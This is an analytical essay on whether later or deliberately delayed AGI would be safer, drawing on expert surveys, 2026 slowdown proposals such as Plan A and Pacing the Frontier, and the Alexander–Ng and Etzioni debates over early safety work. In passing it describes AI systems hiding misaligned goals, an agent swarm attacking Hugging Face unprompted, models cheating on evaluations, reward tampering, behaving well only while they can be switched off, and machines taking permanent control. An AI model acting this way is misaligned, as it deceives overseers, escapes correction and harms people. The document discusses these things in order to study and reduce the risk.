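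Risk estimates for each arrival date don't tell a government what would happen if it delayed AGI. If AGI takes until 2060 because it is hard to build, people will probably have lived with weaker versions for decades, and the last steps may be slow too. Delaying an AGI that is easy to build would add time, along with any side effects of the methods used to stop it, but the AGI would still be easy to build. On the other hand, researchers could use a deliberate delay to study AI systems that are already powerful, which they can't do while they wait for a breakthrough.

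### What extra time could buy

The most obvious benefit of later arrival is more time for safety research. Joe Carlsmith, now at Anthropic but writing for himself, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that at each stage of development, people have to learn how to make the next stage safe, and they fail if that takes longer than the time available. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) for 80,000 Hours, Daniel Kokotajlo said he expects this work to take more than a few months. A capable AI with the wrong goals might realise that it has them and hide them until it no longer needs to, so developers can't rely on finding and fixing each fault. They may also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and retrain a system differently. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers working alone would finish in a decade.

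But some years of research are more useful than others. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares doing safety research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are different, and he thinks that even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists a related reason people give for not slowing down, which is that safety work is best done just before somebody builds the dangerous system.

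If Amodei is right, the preparation time that matters is the time researchers have with systems that resemble the dangerous ones. Someone in 2015 who expected AGI in 2070 could expect 55 years of preparation, but if the decisive breakthrough came in 2068, only the last two years would help much. This is the best reason to think that a late arrival could be nearly as dangerous as an early one, and that a short, well-timed delay could do more good than decades of slow progress.

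Institutions may also improve. In LEAP's ninth wave, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would block or limit the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. The chance rose to 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. If AGI arrived in 2050, governments would probably have many years' practice at this, which they probably wouldn't have if it arrived in 2028. But institutions can also get weaker. The United States and Russia limited their nuclear arsenals by treaty for decades, until the arrangement broke down in 2023 and the last treaty expired in 2026. A later arrival therefore helps only if regulation and international cooperation happen to be strong at the time.

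Smaller accidents could serve as warnings. The LEAP experts gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. They gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. Multiplying these medians gives roughly a 31% chance by 2035, so AGI in 2050 would be about twice as likely as AGI in 2035 to follow such an event. An incident can also serve as a warning if it does little harm. Amodei says two things convinced him to call for a slowdown, and one was an incident this summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to.

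However, an accident reveals only the faults that an AI fails to conceal, and developers may fix only those. In *The Pacing of the Frontier* (August 2026), Mowshowitz quotes Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation, who complains that companies patch the most common kind of cheating they caught in the latest model while the underlying problems grow. A long series of accidents might then produce AI that behaves well in the situations people have thought to check, but not necessarily elsewhere.

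### How later AI could be as dangerous, or worse

Computing power is likely to be much cheaper by the time a late AGI arrives. Kokotajlo worries that companies close to building an AI that improves itself might agree to stop, and that the agreement might then collapse. They would resume with ten or a hundred times as much computing power, and the dangerous period would pass faster. This is a serious objection to a badly designed pause, but a much weaker one to late arrival in general. If AGI is late because it needs enormous amounts of computing power, nobody will have a stockpile waiting when the method is ready.

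More people might also be able to build it. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months as algorithms improve. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a leader that had stopped in 27 months, and a developer with a hundredth would take 53 months. The plausible range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, so the developer with a tenth could take anywhere from about a year and a half to nearly four years. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers would have less computing power for experiments. He thinks an international agreement could hold for at least a few years, but doubts it could last for decades.

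Companies could also waste the extra time. Shavit says that as far as he knows, about 20 of OpenAI's more than 1,000 researchers work on the alignment and control projects he considers critical. If that share stays the same, most of any extra time will go into making AI more capable. The extra time would still help, though less, because twenty people will learn more in thirty years than in three, and other organisations do safety research too.

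The argument that would best support a high risk at every date is that nobody knows how to solve the central problem, which Kokotajlo describes as how to make a mind that is smarter than you and shares your values. Some problems stay unsolved for centuries, and if this is one of them, AGI will be about as dangerous in 2080 as in 2030. But the time people have taken to solve hard problems may be a poor guide once machines can do the research. Kokotajlo finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AIs, each as able as a human researcher and thinking a hundred times as fast, could solve it in a few years. To make those AIs trustworthy, people would first have to solve a smaller version of the same problem.

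Cheaper computing and extra competitors are mainly dangers of holding back an AI that somebody could already build, so a researcher who expects AGI late because it is hard to build can't rely much on them. To justify a high risk estimate, that researcher has to argue that people will waste the extra time, that the relevant safety research might not be able to begin until near the end, or that the problem will remain unsolved however long people work on it. Each belief is reasonable but open to doubt, and it would be odd to expect AGI late without expecting at least some of the decades before it to be useful.

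### What the surveys suggest

If AI researchers thought late AGI was much safer than early AGI, their risk estimates should rise when they expect AGI sooner. ESPAI is a rough test of this. Between 2022 and 2023, its combined date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but the median chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome stayed at 5%.

The size of the expected rise depends on how quickly the risk falls as AGI is delayed. On Lifland's figures, the risk is 55% if AGI arrives in the mid-2030s and 50% if it arrives in 2050. At that rate, bringing AGI forward by 13 years would raise the risk by just under a tenth, from 5% to 5.4% for example, which is too small a change to detect in a survey where people answer in round numbers. If the risk instead halved with every 25 years of delay, the same shift would raise a median of 5% to about 7% and the 2022 mean of 14% to 20%, but the mean in fact fell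 to 9%.

So the results are easier to explain if researchers believe that the date makes little difference, but other explanations are possible. Different people answered in the two years, and news about AI may have made them less worried about its effects while shortening their timelines. Many respondents may not have connected the two questions, since the one about risk asks them to assume that HLMI exists "at some point". The median risk estimate has stayed at 5% since 2016, which could reflect a considered view that timing is unimportant, but respondents could also be answering 5% out of habit.

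LEAP's experts, by contrast, appear to think the speed of AI progress matters a great deal. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them for the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They gave one answer for slow progress, where AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, and another for rapid progress, where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

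| Progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median risk by 2100 is five times as high if progress is rapid. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected earlier disasters to lead to protective rules.

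The 2100 deadline accounts for an unknown part of the difference. In the rapid scenario, very powerful AI exists by 2030, yet half of the risk by 2100 comes after 2050, so the experts evidently expect the danger to last long after it arrives. If AGI carried a 5% risk in its first twenty years and 10% over its first seventy, whenever it arrived, then arrival in 2030 would mean a 10% risk by 2100. If slow progress left only a 40% chance that it arrived in 2080, and it otherwise came after 2100, the risk by 2100 would be 40% × 5%, or 2%. These invented figures match the survey's answers for 2100 exactly, even though late AGI is just as dangerous as early AGI in this example.

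The slow scenario also doesn't specify what happens after 2030. AI could still be only an assistant that year and reach AGI in 2033, which would be early by the standards of most forecasts. Experts who considered this possibility gave a figure that covers both early and late arrivals, and their estimate for AGI that arrives late may be below 2%. The deadline affects the comparison in the opposite direction, so we can't tell from the survey whether the true effect of a late arrival is smaller or larger than fivefold.

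There are two other reasons not to read the table as an estimate of what a slowdown would achieve. Experts may have taken slow progress to 2030 as a sign that AI is hard to build, but a deliberate slowdown would not change how hard it is. The question also covers only deaths, so it leaves out a future in which machines take permanent control and most people survive.

### The 2026 proposals to slow down

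*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, makes the most detailed case for deliberate delay. In this scenario, subtitled "Plan A", the US and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation and not a prediction. The two countries take joint control of the supply of AI chips, find nearly all the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. They then jointly raise the permitted level of AI capability. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts, keep these in secure data centres, and use them for alignment research.

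*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, implies that the danger falls during the first years of delay and later starts to rise again. It gives several reasons why the delay should last a decade or two and not fifty years. Agreements between rivals tend to collapse eventually. China or the US might hide about 1.5% of its chips, and a secret project could use them to build a decisive weapon after somewhat more than a decade. Ordinary university computers may one day be able to train a dangerous AI, which would make inspections useless. Meanwhile, people remain exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which safe AI might help to prevent.

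Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15% even under Plan A. Under current conditions, he thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on people. If that would usually be catastrophic, he expects Plan A's ten-year delay to lower the risk by more than 35 percentage points. In Lifland's old forecast, later arrival periods lower it by five or ten. Both estimates can be reasonable, because Plan A would give researchers most of a decade with human-level AI and force companies to publish their research, and a later arrival date alone guarantees neither.

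The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, also in July, asked for much less. They argue that competition prevents any one company or country from slowing down alone, and they want the tools for a joint slowdown to be ready in case the world needs more time. Mowshowitz stresses that this differs from a pause, which would halt progress at the frontier now. The signatories mostly want AI to keep improving quickly, but not at the explosive speed they expect once AI fully automates its own research. In August Mowshowitz did not think a full pause was warranted either, though he said that could quickly change.

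Amodei, who had signed the statement, went further in September and called for companies to slow down. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to unchecked progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds that it is a mistake to treat AI's risk as a roll of the dice with fixed odds, because the odds depend on how people build and govern AI. That is a fair criticism of any table that gives a single risk for each date, including Lifland's.

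Many critics doubt that any of this can happen. Semafor compared Plan A to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed, and Plan A itself gives something like it only a 5–20% chance. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still good to recommend what would help, even to an audience that probably won't listen. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, President Trump in September rejected a slowdown, saying China would catch up, and Beijing dismissed the calls for one as "fearmongering".

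Carlsmith thinks people are too quick to assume that rivals can't cooperate here. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush has good reason to rush too. But if the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and winning would hardly be worth that. A government that announces that slowing down is impossible therefore gives its rival a reason to rush. The example fails if either government doesn't believe in the danger, since that government will see no reason to hold back.

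Carlsmith worries most that enforcing a slowdown could concentrate power. A domestic regulator can approve AI systems without building any, but no neutral body exists to do that job between the US and China, and searching the world for secret research projects could require frightening surveillance. Democracies could also lose their lead in a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but asks why anyone should let the industry police itself, and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 AI researchers in 2025. Twenty named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, and nearly all favoured more transparency, but they split over whether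 governments should set firm limits, or "red lines". Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so these shares are at best a rough guide to what AI researchers think.

Another objection to delay would apply even if every government cooperated perfectly. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 60 million people die every year, and safe superintelligence might save most of them, so delay means more deaths. Considering only people alive today, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. The case for waiting depends on how quickly the risk falls with each further year.

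Carlsmith tests whether delaying AI is worthwhile by comparing the reduction in AI risk with the other risks people face while they wait. An average person has about a 0.75% chance of dying in any given year. If humanity faces a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI over a century, its yearly risk is about 0.1%. Another year's delay is therefore worthwhile for people now alive if it lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.75 percentage points, and for humanity's long-term survival if it lowers that risk by more than 0.1 points. He thinks the first few years of a slowdown would easily pass this test, because researchers would start with the easiest improvements.

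Lifland's figures fall by about a third of a point a year between the mid-2030s and 2050. If deliberate delay reduced the risk no faster than that, it would meet the threshold for humanity's survival but not the one for people now alive. The second threshold should be somewhat lower, because people who die during the delay lose only a future that AI might have destroyed anyway. At even odds of catastrophe it is 0.38 points, still slightly above Lifland's rate. If Amodei is right that one or two well-used years could greatly reduce the risk, a short slowdown now would easily meet both thresholds.

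## Whether a danger decades away calls for work now

Someone who expects AGI around 2060 and thinks it could destroy humanity still has to decide whether to act in the 2020s. The usual argument for starting now has four premises.

1. AGI will be seriously dangerous when it arrives.
2. Nobody knows when that will be, and it could be decades earlier than the typical forecast.
3. Making it safe may take decades.
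4. Work done now will reduce the danger.

In a December 2025 interview for *MIT Technology Review*, part of a series that Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces, Stuart Russell compared AGI to an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2067 and said nobody would wait until 2066 to think about it. He had made the same point in *Human Compatible* with a story that TIME's *Stuart Russell* retells. An advanced alien civilisation emails humanity to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and gets an automatic out-of-office reply.

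These comparisons show that a late date alone doesn't justify doing nothing, but they are less helpful on whether early work would be useful. Engineers know roughly how they would deflect an asteroid, and a small push decades before impact does as much as a huge one shortly before it. Nobody knows yet what AGI will look like, so early work on it could be wasted. However, AGI's arrival date is also unknown, unlike the asteroid's, and that is a reason to start sooner.

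A rough calculation shows how much depends on the fourth premise. The forecaster from the start of this account gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2036 and a 50% chance by the end of 2060. Suppose making AGI safe takes twenty years of work. If the work starts now, AGI has a 30% chance of arriving before the work is finished. If the work starts in ten years, the chance is 45%. But if ten years of work on today's systems would achieve only as much as one year of work in the late 2030s, starting now would lower the chance only from 45% to about 44%.

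### Alexander's argument

The blogger Scott Alexander made the best-known case for early work in *No Time Like the Present for AI Safety Work*, a 2015 post on Slate Star Codex. He was more than 95% confident in each of three claims: that humans will eventually build human-level AI if they don't destroy themselves first, that AI will then far surpass humans, and that human survival will then depend on the AI's goals. He was only about 50% confident that useful research was already possible, and about 50% confident that people should do it now rather than wait until the need is obvious.

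If each figure assumes that the earlier claims are true, the chance that all five are true is a little above 21%. By Alexander's own numbers, at least one of them is probably false. His argument could still justify some work, because the work cost so little. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of the two best-known institutes in the field at about $1 million each, and Elon Musk had just given $10 million. Alexander remarked that Floyd Mayweather had earned ten times as much from a single boxing match as anyone had ever spent on AI risk. He also wanted to make a stronger claim, that the problem was as important to work on as curing diseases or detecting asteroids. That claim requires an estimate of how much the research would lower the risk, which he didn't give.

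Alexander's readers mostly accepted that AI would one day be dangerous but doubted that anyone could do much about it in 2015. They imagined Alan Turing trying to prevent computer hacking in 1945 by advising people to lock up their punch cards. Alexander replied that the task was to understand problems common to many AI designs, and that nobody was proposing to write a conscience for a machine built in 2075.

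One of Alexander's examples was "wireheading". People with electrodes in certain parts of the brain may press the stimulation button thousands of times an hour and lose interest in everything else. A machine that learns from rewards could similarly take control of its reward signal and neglect its task. Alexander recalled a program, evolved by trial and error, that had raised its score by tampering with the code that calculated it.

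He also gave reasons not to leave the work to later researchers, who would know more about AI. A system might behave well only while humans could switch it off, so tests on weaker systems could give false comfort. The step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take only days or months, which would be too little time to begin research. Even without such surprises, hard problems often take longer than expected. In 1956, leading researchers thought they could make substantial progress in one summer on getting computers to use language.

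The worry about false comfort is a good reason to have some theory before the tests begin, but a weaker reason to rely on theory alone. A theory of machines that nobody has built can also be wrong, and there would be no experiments to correct it.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave the most famous reply the same year. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, he said, but that was too far off for him to know how to work on it productively. He saw no path from the software he was building to evil AI, and thought human-level AI would require significantly different algorithms.

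Fortune (2016) quoted Ng as saying that he didn't object to people starting committees to study the subject, but didn't want to be on one.

The Mars comparison makes the danger seem more remote and manageable than it may be. A Martian city would fill up over generations, in plain view of people who could respond, while AGI might arrive with little warning. But Ng's point about productive work doesn't depend on the comparison. Even if AGI were only thirty years away, it would make little sense to spend a career on a problem that no one could work on productively. Alexander himself gave only even odds that productive work was possible. He and Ng disagreed less than their language suggests, and mostly over whether even odds were enough.

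In Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, Alexander argued that sceptics and believers disagreed about when to start preparing rather than about when human-level AI would arrive. Nick Bostrom, one of the leading believers, expected it later than the researchers he had surveyed did. Yann LeCun, probably the most vocal sceptic, dismissed talk of superintelligence as science fiction but said that people should still think about an AI uprising and design precautions, even if it was very unlikely and distant. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft said that the stakes were so high that even a small chance was worth some time and effort. Alexander's generalisation fits LeCun and Horvitz well but not Ng, whose "hundreds or thousands" of years was much later than most forecasts.

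### The case for waiting

Some researchers who take the danger seriously have argued for leaving much of the work until later. In a passage Alexander quotes, the computer scientist David McAllester predicted that the early stages of AGI would be safe and an excellent test bed for ways of making it friendly. He still thought it prudent to consider the problem in the meantime, because nobody could say when AGI would come. He recalled that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, used to say human-level AI was between five and five hundred years away.

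Waiting is a good plan if the early systems are safe, resemble the later ones and leave enough time for experiments. It fails if progress from the early systems to the dangerous ones is very fast, so people who expect an abrupt jump in capability tend to favour starting theoretical work early.

The argument for early work also needs some chance that AI arrives before other events make the work irrelevant. *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety* illustrates this with two extreme cases. AI safety would not be important if AI were 500 years away and another transformative technology, such as the emulation of human brains on computers, were due in 20. The same would be true if AI certainly wouldn't arrive for a century and a different existential risk were due in 20 years. *The basic argument for AI safety* claims that reasonable uncertainty alone justifies at least a 1% chance that superintelligence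 arrives within five years. A commenter objected that the starting estimate for any given decade should be far below 1%, and that little evidence justified raising it. That objection was fair when the evidence was thinner, but it is hard to maintain now that AI systems are proving famous theorems.

Critics also worry about people AI already harms. Ng thought lost jobs were the bigger problem, and said in a 2017 talk that hype about evil AI was being used to whitewash that problem (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). The essay reposted in Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) says people worried about extinction have "steamrollered" the public conversation. According to Futurism, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci raised dangers such as chatbot addiction at a recent event. When an audience member complained that these were already well known, she answered that she kept hearing people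 discuss mass unemployment versus human extinction instead.

The strength of this objection depends on how much attention the distant danger takes from the others. In 2015, two institutes with $1 million a year each can't have taken much from anyone. By 2023, heads of government were discussing extinction, which could have drawn significant political attention away from other dangers. But Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* reports that policymakers tend to dismiss existential risk as speculative and that they moved away from it at the 2025 AI summit in Paris. Some work also addresses both near and distant dangers, since a company that has to test its systems and report accidents may catch a harmful chatbot as well as a dangerous agent.

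### The Etzioni exchange

In March 2016, Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, tried to settle the matter with a survey. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the main American association for AI research sent a single anonymous question on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers honoured for a long record of important work. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when we would achieve it. Eighty Fellows (41%) replied.

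| Expected arrival of superintelligence | Share of Fellows |
|---|---|
| By 2026 | 0% |
| Between 2026 and 2041 | 7.5% |
| After 2041 | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni reported the results in *MIT Technology Review* under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He considered 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that 92.5% of the Fellows did not see superintelligence as a threat within that horizon.

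Stuart Russell was one of the Fellows who had answered "more than 25 years". He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Their article, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that Müller and Bostrom had. More than half of the respondents in Müller and Bostrom's group of most-cited authors gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. Bostrom had also written that his case did not depend on a breakthrough being near. Dafoe and Russell wrote that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore catastrophic climate change.

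Dafoe and Russell are right that a late date doesn't imply the absence of a threat. That inference assumes that nothing more than 25 years away can be a threat, which is what the two sides disagreed about. The answer "more than 25 years" covered both 2042 and 2500, and a Fellow whose best guess was 2045 could still have seen a considerable chance of superintelligence by 2035. Etzioni could also have reported from the same answers that 75% of the experts expected superintelligence to arrive one day.

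The survey was good evidence against the claim that experts thought superintelligence was imminent. Some newspaper readers may have believed this, but Bostrom hadn't said it. Etzioni also addressed risk directly. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes him as saying that the popular dystopian vision confuses intelligence with autonomy. If he was right that a very intelligent machine need not act on its own, AI might be safe whenever it arrived. His survey didn't test whether other experts agreed.

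Dafoe and Russell also warned against trusting experts who say that a technology is far away or impossible. On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This example shows that a confident dismissal can be badly wrong, but not how often that happens. Experts have been right that many technologies, such as commercial fusion power, were distant.

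In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said that he and his critics agreed that statements about AI risk should be assessed using data, and that the rest would become clear with time. He did not defend his inference from late forecast dates that AI poses no threat.

### What researchers want to prioritise

ESPAI comes closer to testing what researchers think about early work. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues summarised Russell's argument that with highly advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". They then asked respondents how important and difficult the problem was, and how valuable it was to work on it today.

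Just over half of respondents thought the problem very important (41%) or among the most important in the field (13%). A similar share considered it harder (36%) or much harder (21%) than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. The pattern was the same in 2022.

The answers are consistent if many respondents doubt the fourth premise of the argument for early work. A problem can be important and still be a poor choice for the next research project, because nobody knows how to attack it or better tools are on the way. The answers on difficulty support early work, since a hard problem is likely to need more time. The survey didn't collect respondents' reasons, so we can't tell how many had considered this.

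In answer to another question, 70% said society should give AI safety research a higher priority than it has now, up from 49% in 2016 and 68% in 2022. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* also found that only 11% thought safety already had too high a priority. These answers are limited evidence of support for early work, because Grace and colleagues defined safety research as any research mainly aimed at reducing the risks of AI. That includes making today's chatbots more reliable, so someone could want much more of it without caring about AGI. The 70% also includes anyone who wanted only a small increase.

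### Why stated risk and behaviour differ

On every version of the question, at least 38% of ESPAI's respondents put the risk of a disaster on the scale of extinction at 10% or more, but only 10.3% said they had thought extensively about the social effects of AI smarter than humans. So at least a quarter of respondents gave a risk of 10% or more and had not thought extensively about those effects. Bayesian Investor's *Why Don’t AI Researchers Panic?* (2017) described a similar mismatch in the 2016 survey, where researchers gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance but were divided over whether this made the problem important to work on.

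People who work on AI safety often attribute the gap to habits of mind. One is confusing two kinds of caution. Investors in a toll bridge are cautious if they assume light traffic, while its engineers are cautious if they assume heavy traffic. A researcher who avoids dramatic predictions is showing the investors' kind of caution, when the situation may call for the engineers' kind. Researchers may also assume that AGI will be much like the systems they already know, or find the end of humanity too abstract to imagine it happening to their own families.

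Another explanation is that everyone is waiting for someone else to react. In 1968, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. AI researchers who see calm colleagues may likewise conclude that there is no emergency, while their colleagues draw the same conclusion from them. If so, no sign of danger may ever be clear enough to make worrying socially acceptable.

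These explanations all assume that researchers believe the numbers they give. Critics reply that many don't, because a researcher who distrusts long abstract arguments may never seriously consider the possibility of extinction. Someone can evidently take the danger seriously enough to sign a public warning without having a probability in mind. Lila Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, signed the 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI with nuclear war. When Fortune (2026) asked in August how likely extinction was, Ibrahim answered "It's not zero" and said that anything more precise would be a guess.

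Researchers may also have ordinary reasons to carry on as before. One may believe in a 10% risk but think that their own work on, say, medical imaging does nothing to increase it. Others may expect that if they left the field, someone less careful would take their job. These views are not necessarily inconsistent with believing in the risk, although they are convenient for the people who hold them.

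The explanations suggest different remedies. If researchers are waiting for permission to worry, they should change their behaviour when respected colleagues speak out. If they distrust abstract arguments, incidents and experiments should persuade them more. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) compares doubts about AI risk to other kinds of scientific scepticism and proposes ways to reduce them among researchers. But reading warnings barely changed the opinions of Field's survey respondents, which suggests that better-written arguments wouldn't change them much either. Recent events don't show which remedy works better, because Hinton and Bengio spoke out in 2023 just as chatbots were making the danger look more concrete.

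### What shorter timelines show about the advice

Ng's guess of hundreds or thousands of years now looks far too long. In 2015 he saw no path from existing software to anything that would turn evil, but eleven years later a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. As of March, Ng thought AGI was decades away, according to QOSHE's *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away* (2026). The two guesses are not strictly comparable, because the first was about evil AI and the second about AGI, but his analogy with overpopulation on Mars is a poor one for a danger that might be decades away.

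None of the Fellows in Etzioni's survey expected superintelligence by March 2026, and it had not arrived by then. But in November, Lifland and colleagues forecast a substantial chance that AI of roughly that kind would arrive before 2028, near the start of the period that only 7.5% of the Fellows chose. If AGI arrives in 2030, people who began preparing in 2015 will have had fifteen years to prepare, compared with about seven for people who waited for ChatGPT.

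All this supports the premise that the date was uncertain, but it doesn't show that the extra eight years were worth much. Ng was right that AI would need significantly different algorithms, since the transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017. Detailed safety work on the systems of 2015 would mostly have addressed the wrong kind of AI. Alexander's more general approach did better, since wireheading resembles the cheating that now makes METR's measurements so hard to interpret. But anticipating the problem did not solve it, and AI systems still cheat.

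People in the field disagree about what the early theory achieved. In an online discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, one commenter doubted that the previous ten years of work amounted to a tenth of what was needed. Another thought progress was fast enough to solve the problem in a hundred years if the world's technology stopped advancing in the meantime, a pace much too slow if AGI arrives in 2060.

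Early warnings may also have done harm. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) argues that the people who wanted to slow AI down have only accelerated it. Some of the history supports this. Shane Legg, who was on Alexander's 2015 list of worried researchers, wrote about preparing for superintelligence before co-founding DeepMind, and worried people later founded Anthropic. But nobody can say how fast AI would have developed without them, and companies with no interest in safety had plenty of commercial reasons to build it.

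The choice facing somebody who expects AGI in 2060 has changed since 2015, because researchers can now run experiments on AI that cheats or hides what it is doing, instead of having to imagine it. Ng's complaint that there is no productive way to work on the problem is therefore much weaker, at least if AGI will resemble today's systems. If AGI depends on another invention as important as the transformer, some of the current experiments will again turn out to have studied the wrong kind of system. Laws, inspection methods and agreements between governments are more likely to remain useful, and they can take decades to develop.
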